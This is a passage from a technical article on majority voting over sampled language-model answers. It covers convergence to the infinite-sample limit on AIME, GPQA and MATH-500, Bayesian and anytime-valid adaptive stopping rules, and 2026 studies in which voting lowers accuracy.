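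AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so neither 60671 on problem 22 nor 487/3 on problem 13 could be correct. A program could discard both before counting votes, without knowing the correct answers. On problem 22, that would leave 45 correct samples and at most 69 others, so the correct answer would win unless another answer was at least as common. The filter would probably not help on problem 13, because only five of Phi-4-reasoning's 160 samples were correct.

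Neither model ever solved problem 15, and 147 was the most common answer for both. Phi-4-reasoning does win problem 30, which GPT-OSS-20B loses.

Many wrong majority votes can't be corrected by choosing a different answer from the same samples, because the correct answer isn't among them. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B and an 8B model on 150 contest problems, 30 of them from AIME 2026. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer only 43% of the time (95% interval: 32% to 56%).

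The AIME 2025 counts imply almost the same figure. With infinitely many samples, majority voting would get eight questions wrong in total across GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning. At the models' observed success rates on these questions, a batch of 16 samples would contain the correct answer about 41% of the time.

### How a finite log stands in for the limit

The published limit is the score of a vote over the whole log, and votes over far fewer samples come fairly close to it. The next table gives Komiyama and colleagues' scores, as percentages, for one sample, a vote over five samples, and the limit.

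| Model and exam | One sample | Vote of five | Limit | Share of the gain reached with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 84% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 64.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 65% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2024 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 86% |

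The five-sample scores have intervals of roughly ±0.6 to ±2.6 points, so the shares are approximate, especially for Qwen3-30B, whose possible improvement is so small. In every row, though, the first four extra samples account for at least half of the improvement.

The rest takes far more sampling. Komiyama and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy keeps improving between 10 and 100 votes on all four benchmarks, and they put the useful range at up to about 100 to 1,000 samples. Later improvements can be small. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes added 0.2 to 0.6 points.

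A worst-case calculation shows on which questions the vote converges slowly. A vote is least accurate when all the wrong samples on a question give the same answer. The two-answer formula gives the accuracy in that case, if we treat GPT-OSS-20B's observed success rates as exact.

| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | One sample | Vote of 10 | Vote of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 11 (61 of 85 correct) | 72% | 92% | over 99% |
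| Problem 7 (52 of 85 correct) | 61% | 76% | 99% |
| Problem 23 (45 of 85 correct) | 53% | 57% | 72% |
| Whole exam | 74% | 80% | 83% |

In the worst case, where all the wrong answers to a problem are the same, ten votes are nearly enough to settle problem 11 and a hundred are enough for problem 7, but problem 23 is still unsettled at a hundred. The exam score can't exceed 83% in this case, because the correct answers to problems 13 and 28 win only if the wrong answers are split. If no wrong answer appears twice, a vote of ten would score about 91%. The true score for ten votes is probably in the upper part of the range between these two cases, since the measured score for five votes was close to the top of its range.

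On problem 23, the worst case is 45 correct samples against 40 that all give the same wrong answer, a margin of 5/85, or about 6 points. The 4/γ² rule is slightly cautious here. With 1.645 in place of 2, which is enough for the vote to be right 95% of the time, it gives

$$N\approx\left(\frac{1.645}{\gamma}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.645}{0.059}\right)^2\approx 780$$

The question may need about 800 samples, more than nine times the 85 in the log. If the true margin were 6 points, the wrong answer would get the most votes in about 29% of logs of that size. Problem 7 has a margin of at least 22 points in the log, and the same calculation gives about 50 samples.

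### Questions that a larger log could flip

The plotted curves can't reveal such errors, because Komiyama and colleagues drew the answers for every vote from the same log that supplied the limit. A vote over 100 answers from a log of 85 has to reuse some, and as votes get larger, they always settle on the log's most common answer. The curve would approach the published limit even if that answer weren't the model's most common one.

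The counts of correct samples show which questions are in doubt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the vote could turn from right to wrong on problems 13, 23 and 28, where a wrong answer may be close behind the correct one. It could turn from wrong to right on problem 30, if the wrong answer 188 appeared only slightly more often than the correct answer, which appeared 14 times. The model's infinite-sample limit on AIME 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 80.0% to 93.3%.

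Phi-4-reasoning has more such questions despite its larger log. Its majority answer could become wrong on problems 10, 18, 23, 24, 29 and 30, and right on problem 22, which gives a range from 63.3% to 86.7%. Problem 18 is included even though 87 of its 160 samples are correct, because the correct answer would lead by only 14 votes if the other 73 samples all gave the same answer.

The remaining losses could be near ties only if the wrong samples were spread over more than 20 different answers per question. Problem 15 can't be a near tie in either log unless 735 is a correct answer the models almost never give and every wrong answer is nearly as rare.

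These ranges are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every doubtful question goes the same way and that wrong answers match as often as the counts allow. GPT-OSS-20B's errors seldom match in batches of five, so its lead on problem 23 is probably much wider than 6 points. The released log contains the answers, so anyone can replace the worst case with the actual runner-up on each question, though the margin would still include sampling error.

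Fresh samples provide a more direct check. Ma and Zhang followed each 16-sample vote with eight more samples from the same model, and changed the answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and it never happened when they required seven or eight to agree. The new samples usually confirmed the vote, but when the vote was wrong, they most often did not agree on any answer.

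This makes large reversals unlikely, even after 16 samples. Close reversals are still possible, because an answer that leads by a few percentage points will seldom appear in five samples out of eight. The limit scores are therefore fairly reliable on most questions but uncertain on a few. On a 30-question exam, two reversals in the same direction change the score by 6.7 points.

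## Reaching the limit with fewer samples

Some questions need far more samples than others. GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer all 85 times on five AIME 2025 problems, so a handful of samples would have been enough for those. The vote on problem 23 might need about 800. Adaptive stopping saves computation by deciding when to stop sampling each question based on how clearly the answers so far agree.

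### The stopping rule

Komiyama and colleagues approximate best-of-infinity with a short loop:

1. Ask the model the question once and extract its answer.
2. Add the answer to the counts.
3. Calculate how strongly the counts support the current leader as the modal answer.
4. Stop if this evidence reaches a chosen threshold or the number of samples reaches a cap. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The program then returns the most frequent answer. The cap was 100 samples in their main experiments.

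Step 3 uses Bayesian statistics, which requires a prior that describes which answer distributions are plausible before any sampling. The usual prior for a fixed list of outcomes is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every way of dividing 100% among them. That works for the four answer choices in GPQA Diamond, but on most mathematics questions nobody knows in advance which answers the model might give. Komiyama and colleagues therefore use a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to an open-ended list. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how readily new answers appear. After n samples, the next answer is new with probability α/(α + n). With their α = 0.3, this probability is 23% after one sample and 9% after three.

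The exact calculation is awkward, so they approximate it with an ordinary Dirichlet distribution that has one entry for each answer seen so far and a final entry, α, for everything unseen. If the s answers seen so far have counts N₁ to N_s, with N₁ the largest, the probability that the leader is the modal answer is

$$P=\Pr\Big[X_1\ge\max_{i\neq 1}X_i\Big],\qquad X\sim\text{Dirichlet}(N_1+1,\dots,N_s+1,\alpha)$$

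The extra 1 in each count is a practical adjustment that makes the rule stop sooner. The program estimates P by drawing 1,000 sets of probabilities from this distribution and counting how often the leading answer has the highest probability.

The threshold applies to a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. Here it is the probability of the observed answers if the leader is the modal answer, divided by their probability if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, this equals the odds in favor of the leader after sampling divided by the odds before sampling. Komiyama and colleagues set the earlier odds at 1 to s, which amounts to giving the s answers and the unseen entry equal chances. The Bayes factor is then

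$$\text{BF}=s\cdot\frac{P}{1-P}$$

### Three matching answers and a split vote

Suppose the first three samples all give the same answer. The distribution has two entries, 3 + 1 = 4 for that answer and 0.3 for all unseen answers. That answer's probability follows a Beta(4, 0.3) distribution, which has 98.9% of its weight above one half. With s = 1, the Bayes factor is 0.989/0.011, or about 89.

If the counts are instead 3, 2 and 1, the entries are 4, 3, 2 and 0.3. The leader has the largest probability in only 58% of draws, so the Bayes factor is 3 × 0.58/0.42, or about 4.2. The same formulas give the other values in this table.

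| Counts of each answer | Probability that the leader is modal | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 14 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 37 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 89 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 204 |
| 3, 1 | 81% | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 58% | 4.2 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 92% | 34 |

A single dissenting answer reduces the Bayes factor from 89 to about 8. The last two rows have the same proportions, but ten times as many samples make the evidence much stronger.

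Komiyama and colleagues tried thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 30, 100, 300 and higher. A single answer has a Bayes factor of about 14, so by these formulas sampling would nearly always stop after one answer at any threshold up to 10. At a threshold of 30, it usually stops after two matching answers, and at 100, after three or four. The number varies because the Bayes factor is estimated from 1,000 draws, which introduces random error. With three matching answers, the estimate exceeds 100 about a third of the time. Very high thresholds are hard to tell apart, since the largest finite value that 1,000 draws can give is 999 times s.

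The probabilities in the table depend on a prior that favors models that mostly repeat themselves, so they can be far too high for a question on which the model's answers vary more. On the invented question from the first section, the model gives its modal answer, 84, with probability 0.45. The first two samples match 32% of the time, and 36% of those matches are on an answer other than 84. The first four all match less than 5% of the time, and 12% of those matches are on another answer. A higher threshold therefore prevents many early mistakes but requires more samples on every easy question.

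### What the theorems guarantee

Komiyama and colleagues prove that their rule converges to best-of-infinity as both the threshold and the cap go to infinity. The proof assumes that the model has finitely many possible answers to the question and that the modal answer is unique. Under these assumptions, the modal answer almost certainly takes the lead for good at some point. Only finitely many combinations of answers are possible before that point, so a high enough threshold prevents the rule from stopping too soon. The theorem gives no error rate for a threshold of 30 or 100.

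A second theorem limits the number of samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule stops within a number of samples of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\,\log\big(|A|\cdot\max(B,\,1/\delta)\big)$$

where γ is the margin, B is the threshold and |A| is the number of possible answers. Raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 less than doubles the bound. Komiyama and colleagues note that the dependence on γ and δ is the best possible, because even deciding which of two coins lands heads more often takes on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² tosses. No stopping rule can therefore settle a near tie cheaply. In practice, the cap ends the sampling on many such questions, and the rule returns whichever answer happens to be ahead.

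### Samples and tokens saved

The adaptive rule saves the most samples on questions where the model almost always gives the same answer. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, it matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of 10 with an average of three samples per question, and that of a fixed vote of 100 with an average of about 10. Komiyama and colleagues tested the rule over 100 runs, drawing answers from their stored log. It also beat fixed voting for the same amount of compute with four other models and on two further datasets, one of Japanese clinical texts and one of olympiad mathematics. The olympiad scores exclude questions that the model never answered correctly in 100 attempts.

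Adaptive stopping reduces tokens by a smaller percentage than samples, because the easy questions on which it stops early tend to have short solutions. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and take 1,000 tokens per solution, while the other 10% take 5,000. A fixed vote of 10 uses an average of 14,000 tokens per question. If an adaptive rule stops after two samples on the easy questions and 12 on the hard ones, the average falls to three samples and 7,800 tokens, which is 70% fewer samples but only 44% fewer tokens. Komiyama and colleagues put the overall saving in their MATH-500 experiment at two to five times.

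Adaptive stopping can also be slower. A vote with a fixed number of samples can generate them all at once, but an adaptive vote has to wait for each answer before deciding whether to request another. Drawing samples in small batches would reduce the delay but waste a few samples.

Other methods share one budget among many questions. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two: Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency estimates how hard each question is, and BlendASC gives more samples to questions whose answers are less certain than the others'. The survey also describes a much simpler rule, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window agree.

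### The earlier Beta rule

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced the rule that Komiyama and colleagues used as their main comparison. It looks only at the two most common answers, with counts v₁ and v₂, and calculates the probability that the leader would stay ahead of the runner-up if sampling continued. As *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it, this is

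$$\Pr\big[p_1>\tfrac12\big]=1-I_{1/2}(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)$$

where p₁ is the leader's share of the probability that the two answers have between them, and I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can compute. Sampling stops when the probability exceeds 0.95. If all the answers so far agree, the formula reduces to 1 − (1/2)^(v₁+1), which is 0.938 after three answers and 0.969 after four, so the rule stops at four. After one dissenting answer, the leader needs six votes.

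Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 reasoning and programming datasets with three models that are now old. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it reduced the average number of samples per question from 40 to 10, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, needed an average of 21.7 samples. The largest reduction, 7.9-fold, was on a set of true-or-false logic questions. At an average of 10 samples per question on GSM8K, the adaptive rule was about three points more accurate than a vote over a fixed number of samples.

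The Beta rule ignores every answer except the top two. Counts of 3, 2 and 1 give the same probability, 0.66, as counts of 3 and 2, although the third answer could also turn out to be the most common. Aggarwal and colleagues tried two fuller versions. One compared the leader with every answer seen so far, and the other allowed for unseen answers by using a Chinese restaurant process, a way of generating samples from a Dirichlet process. Both performed about as well as the Beta rule but took about 0.1 seconds per calculation instead of 0.03 milliseconds. Even 0.1 seconds is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a solution.

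Komiyama and colleagues report that, with GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4-reasoning and EXAONE-Deep-32B, their Bayes factor rule was always at least as good as the Beta rule, and better in several cases. The 2023 results suggest that stopping adaptively matters more than the choice of prior. Allowing for more rival answers may help more on contest problems, where a model's wrong answers are often scattered.

### Stopping with a guaranteed error rate

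Neither rule limits how often it stops on an answer that isn't the most probable one. Consider a question with two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The first four samples all match 12.5% of the time, and the Beta rule then stops. In 46% of those cases, the answer is the less probable one. Each further sample adds another opportunity to stop by chance. A statistical test designed for a fixed sample size loses its stated error rate when someone repeats it after every sample and stops at the first favorable result.

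Anytime-valid tests solve this problem, and they are easiest to understand as bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each sample, bets at even odds that the next vote will go to the leader instead of a chosen rival. If the leader is not more probable than the rival, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/ε dollars is then at most ε. For a 5% error rate, a program can check the wealth after every sample and stop when it reaches 20 dollars.

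Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, built a stopping rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate from two such bets. One compares the leader with the runner-up, and the other compares it with all the remaining answers combined. The rule stops when both bets have reached 1/ε. For the bet against the runner-up, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples as

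$$N\approx\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25, as in the invented question, this is about 105 samples at a 5% error rate. The other two answers have a combined probability of 0.30, and the same approximation gives about 200 samples for the second bet. A fixed vote would return the modal answer 95% of the time with about 50 samples, but choosing that number in advance requires knowing the margin.

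Even when the samples are unanimous, the leader needs at least seven votes at a 5% error rate with one of the recommended priors, compared with four for the Beta rule. Other certificates need far more samples. The rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) can't stop before 53 unanimous samples at the same error rate. With a cap of 20 samples per question, it never stopped early, so the paper used a rule that needs fewer samples but gives no certificate.

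Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found modest sample savings on MATH-500. With a cap of 100 samples and a 10% error rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 74.9 samples on average and matched the fixed vote's accuracy of 62.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version used 86.5. Allowing a 40% error rate lowered the 7B average only to 73.1, which suggests that many questions would have reached the cap however lenient the rule was. These models are much weaker than GPT-OSS-20B, so the gap between these savings and those of Komiyama and colleagues isn't due only to the guarantee.

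The second bet makes the certificate unsuitable for questions with many scattered wrong answers. On problem 13 of AIME 2025, the correct answer was the most common in GPT-OSS-20B's samples, but with only 20%. If that is its true probability, the answers outside the top two have a combined probability of at least 60%, and the leader will almost never win a bet against all of them together.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Komiyama, a co-author, had earlier avoided guarantees of this kind partly because the number of possible answers is unknown and perhaps unlimited. To handle that problem, CITE bets on a target answer against the most common rival. It also calculates a lower bound on the target's probability and an upper bound on the probability of any single answer that hasn't appeared yet. At a 5% error rate, the upper bound is about 18% after 30 samples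 and 7% after 100. CITE stops when the bet succeeds and the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. Its expected number of samples depends on the target's probability and margin, but not on how many answers are possible.

In one simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the modal answer in 93% of runs with a cap of 512 samples, using 234 on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified it in at most 0.2% of runs, even with a cap of 2,048. On a set of olympiad science questions, GPT-OSS-20B gave about 250 different answers per question, and CITE certified about twice as many answers as the Martingale Majority Certificate with a cap of 1,024. The two methods performed similarly on a clinical benchmark where the models' answers were more concentrated.

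CITE requires the user to choose a target answer before sampling, for example from a separate pilot batch. Ota and colleagues do not settle whether their bound on the number of samples would hold if the target could change to whichever answer is leading. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids choosing a target by testing every answer and returning the first to pass. This method, E-RWSC, was more accurate than CITE and used fewer tokens, but it certifies only answers with more than half the probability. E-RWSC can use a reward model to decide how much to bet, and a bad reward model delays the certificate but does not invalidate it.

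The three methods therefore differ in which leading answers they can certify. The last two columns use the invented question's probabilities and the observed frequencies on problem 13 as the true probabilities.

| Method | Condition on the leading answer | Invented question, leader at 45% | Problem 13, leader at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-RWSC | More than half the probability | No | No |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | More probable than the runner-up, and than all the remaining answers combined | Yes | No |
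| CITE | More probable than every other answer | Yes | Yes |

All three guarantees assume independent samples. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) notes that dependence between samples can invalidate the betting argument, because earlier answers might then make the next bet favorable even when the leading answer is not the modal one.

### Why a certified answer can be wrong

A certificate for the modal answer limits the risk that more sampling would change the result, but not the risk that the result is wrong, as Ota and colleagues state explicitly. If GPT-OSS-20B's most probable answer to problem 30 of AIME 2025 is the wrong answer 188, CITE would eventually certify it. The Bayes factor has the same limitation, since three matching answers give a value of 89 whether they are right or wrong. So if the model's infinite-sample limit on AIME 2025 is 90.0%, a perfect stopping rule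 would also score 90.0%.

This matters more for weaker models. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* reports that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. According to the paper, the best way to divide a fixed budget among questions is to put most of it where the correct answer leads narrowly, and little where the vote is already decided or a wrong answer leads. Following this plan exactly requires knowing the correct answers.

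Its own certificate uses gold answers, but only for a set of calibration questions. It gives an upper bound on the error rate of a whole recipe, which includes the prompt, the number of samples, the stopping rule, the answer extraction and anything else that affects the output. The bound stays valid when someone tries many recipes on the same questions and keeps the best, whereas an ordinary confidence limit does not, because the best recipe's score is probably partly due to luck. Among 25 recipes for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a nominal 95% upper limit on the selected recipe's error rate was too low in 22.5% of random splits of the data.

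To get a valid bound, the user assigns each recipe a prior weight before seeing the data, and choosing a recipe with less weight loosens the bound. If a recipe with prior weight P(a) has a measured error rate L̂ on n questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate L satisfies

$$\text{kl}(\hat L\,\|\,L)\le\frac{1}{n}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(a)}+\log\frac{2\sqrt n\,n(n+1)}{\delta}\right]$$

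The term kl measures how far apart two error rates are, and the largest L that satisfies the inequality is the certified upper bound. With 659 calibration questions and equal weights on votes of one, three, five and nine samples, the chosen recipe had a certified error rate of at most 10.9% at 95% confidence, and its error rate on separate test questions was 3.9%. Even a recipe with no errors on the 659 questions would have a bound of about 3.2%.

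Someone could use this method to tune the threshold of an adaptive stopping rule and still get a valid bound on its error rate. The bound applies to the average over questions like those in the calibration set. It doesn't show which answers are wrong, and it may not hold for a harder exam.

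## Studies in which voting lowers accuracy

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, majority voting over many samples selects that answer even if some samples are correct. Two 2026 studies of small models measured how often voting lowers accuracy.

Bahuguna published the first of these studies in August 2026 and has since revised it twice. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times, at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as harmed if a majority vote over 64 samples had a lower expected accuracy on it than one random sample. Bahuguna formed hypotheses from 47 of the questions, recorded the hypotheses with numerical thresholds, then tested them on the other 151.

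Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 questions for Qwen (95% interval: 49.5% to 63.6%) and on 65.7% for Llama (59.1% to 71.7%). Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

### Harm on most questions, but a higher average

A vote of 64 uses nearly all the samples Bahuguna collected for a question, so voting almost always moves the question's expected score from its single-sample accuracy to either 0% or 100%. A correct answer that loses the vote must have less than half of the samples, so voting can lower a question's score by at most 50 percentage points. With four options, a correct answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise the score by almost 75 points. The largest loss in the study was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

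Bahuguna also scored an oracle that chooses between one sample and a vote of 64 on each question. Its accuracy was 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. The amount by which it exceeds always voting is the total harm from voting, and the amount by which it exceeds a single sample is the total benefit.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that voting harms | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average loss on each | 16 points | 15 points |
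| Effect on the benchmark score | −9.3 points | −9.7 points |
| Questions that the vote gets right | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Average gain on each | 33 points | 44 points |
| Effect on the benchmark score | +12.0 points | +13.7 points |
| Net change | +2.7 points | +4.0 points |

The high rates of harm mostly reflect that these models' most common answer is usually wrong. Voting lowered accuracy on 112 of the 125 questions where Qwen's vote was wrong, and on 130 of 136 for Llama. On the few remaining questions, essentially none of the samples were correct, so voting had almost no accuracy to lower. The registered prediction that voting would harm at least 33% of the held-out questions was easy to meet, because the models' votes are right only about a third of the time. The results were 60.3% and 65.6%.

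Qwen's average gain is less well supported than the harm rate because it comes entirely from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. On the 151 held-out questions, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting, while Llama rose from 25.2% to 30.5% with voting. Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so Bahuguna treats Qwen as the stronger demonstration.

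### Deciding from a few samples when to vote

A program could skip the vote on questions where voting lowers accuracy if it could identify them from a few samples. Bahuguna tested two rules for identifying them and examined a third signal.

The agreement rule draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least six agree; otherwise it votes over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, each about 0.1 percentage points below always voting, and used 63% and 71% as many samples. None of the 22 versions Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than always voting.

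This is partly because of the design. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule can save samples but has little chance to improve accuracy. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness, and Bahuguna doesn't explain why. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right on 52.5% of questions, compared with about 30% on the rest. At the same level of agreement, Llama was right on only 28.6%, slightly lower than on its least consistent questions. But Llama reached that level on just 35 questions, so its true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%.

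The intervals for the rule itself are far wider. For Qwen, the rule captured 0.8% of the oracle's lead over always voting on the held-out questions, with an interval from −89% to 68%. For Llama, it captured −1.6%, with an interval from −93% to 74%. Bahuguna had predicted at most 10% and judged the prediction by the point estimate alone, so it passed. The data are compatible with a rule that captures two thirds of the possible improvement, or one that lowers accuracy by almost as much as the oracle raises it.

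The other rule used token entropy, which is low when the model strongly favors one next token. It returned the most common of four answers if their average entropy was low, and otherwise voted over 64 answers. For both models, its accuracy on the held-out questions was within 0.1 points of always voting, even though Bahuguna had chosen the entropy threshold on those same questions. There are no intervals for the share of the oracle's lead that the rule captured. The rule made little difference to accuracy because Qwen's solutions averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so average entropy mainly measured how predictable the prose was.

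Bahuguna then examined only the answer token in new samples from Qwen. The answer-token margin is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter, and is unrelated to the margin of a vote. Even in samples whose answer differed from the most common one, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one in favor of the chosen letter. The reasoning before the answer apparently determines which letter Qwen writes.

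Across all questions, the margin was above 10 for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within a question, the average difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2). A high margin is therefore weak evidence that a question is easy, but it doesn't help choose between samples that disagree. Bahuguna did not build a rule from the margin, and a more elaborate use of it might still work.

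Even a perfect warning that the vote is wrong would help less than it seems. The losses in the table imply that on the questions voting harms, a random sample is right only about 16% of the time for Qwen and 15% for Llama. Someone who knew the vote was wrong would do better to guess blindly among the other three letters, which is right a third of the time. Doing better than that requires evidence about which of the three is correct.

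The solutions themselves provide some evidence of that kind. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts each solution off partway and has the model finish it again. Correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. According to Bahuguna, this held for all 20 pairings of a reasoning model with a benchmark, though the signal ranged from barely better than chance to fairly strong.

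Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) found in *ARBITER* that most direct attempts to correct a vote made it worse. Their own method has the model describe the interpretation of the question behind each of the two leading answers, then solve the question again. It overturns the vote only if the new attempts favor the runner-up strongly enough to outweigh the original count. With Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice high school mathematics, this raised accuracy by about four points, or 22% of the possible improvement.

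Running code can also help correct voted answers. Ma and Zhang had models write eight programs for each contest problem and replaced the voted answer if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Replacements were rare, so the true rate of new errors may be above zero.

### Greedy decoding as the baseline

Whereas Bahuguna compared voting with a random sample, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They tested two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, in 16-bit form and in a compressed 4-bit form. Each model answered 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.7. The last two columns show the percentage of problems on which voting corrected a greedy error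 and the percentage on which it replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one.

| Model and test | Greedy | Vote of five | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 4-bit, GSM8K | 20.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4-bit, GSM8K | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 16-bit, MATH-500 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
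| Qwen 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 16-bit, MATH-500 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 4-bit, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Voting improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings. The exception was 4-bit Qwen on MATH-500, where voting corrected 8 wrong answers but made 14 correct ones wrong, leaving accuracy three points below greedy decoding. If voting were equally likely to make either kind of change, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The result also comes from a single run, and Yang and colleagues say that repeating it is the first experiment they would add.

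Greedy decoding is a sensible baseline for someone choosing a method, because it takes one run and involves almost no randomness. But voting can be less accurate than greedy decoding and still more accurate than a single random sample. For a weak model, random samples can be less accurate than the greedy answer, as Wang and colleagues found with UL2-20B, and voting may recover only part of the difference.

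The rate of spoiled answers also includes errors that occur by chance because only five samples are drawn. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the greedy answer is right, and each random sample is right 60% of the time. A vote of five will be wrong 32% of the time, and each of those errors counts as a spoiled answer. The vote is still more accurate than a single random sample, and a large enough vote would almost always be right.

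Bad luck of this kind probably explains some of the harm. Five samples from 16-bit Qwen contained 3.8 different answers on average. Across the models, 80% to 90% of the spoiled answers came from votes in which the winner had at most two of the five samples. Yang and colleagues doubt that drawing more samples would help, since the correct answer was often among the five and still lost the vote. But a two-vote winner is weak evidence about which answer is most probable, and they tested only five-sample votes.

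They also trained a program to decide from the greedy run whether to vote. Their best versions skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and kept 98% to 99% of the accuracy of voting. The lower ends of the intervals for the accuracy kept were between 76% and 86%, so the saving in computation is much better established than the small loss of accuracy. The version that skipped 99% of the votes was practically greedy decoding, which was only half a point less accurate than voting in that setting.

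### Four letters or a thousand integers

The GPQA results may not carry over to competition mathematics, because errors on an AIME problem can be spread over 999 integers rather than a GPQA question's three wrong options. GPQA's question writers also chose those options to be plausible.

Komiyama and colleagues tested six reasoning models on both kinds of question, and on MATH-500, which also has open answers. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond in percent, then the share of single-sample errors that majority voting over unlimited samples removes on each test.

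| Model | GPQA, one sample | GPQA, limit | Errors removed, GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 72.2 | 22% | 44% | 61% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 65.8 | 72.7 | 20% | 54% | 53% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 67.0 | 70.7 | 11% | 6% | 21% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 58.4 | 62.6 | 10% | 29% | 33% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 9% | 31% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0 | 73.2 | 4% | 13% | 30% |

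Voting removes a smaller share of errors on GPQA Diamond than on AIME 2025 for every model, and a smaller share than on MATH-500 for all but one. This fits the answer-format explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the benchmarks also cover different subjects. A misunderstanding of chemistry might produce the same wrong answer in any format.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured agreement on the two formats directly. Fifty-three graduate students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The full model's most common answer made up an average of 89% of the samples on GPQA Diamond and 46% on the AIME. That answer was correct on 48% of GPQA Diamond questions and 17% of AIME questions. When at least 80% of the model's samples agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time (interval 40% to 56%). Agreement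 predicted correctness better on the AIME in every comparison, although many of the AIME samples had no readable answer.

The order of the options can also create agreement. Ding reshuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and checked whether a model's most common answer still had the same content. It did on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for the full GPT-4.1. Both models chose D too rarely, whichever option was listed there. Open-ended questions can't produce this kind of false agreement because they have no options to order.

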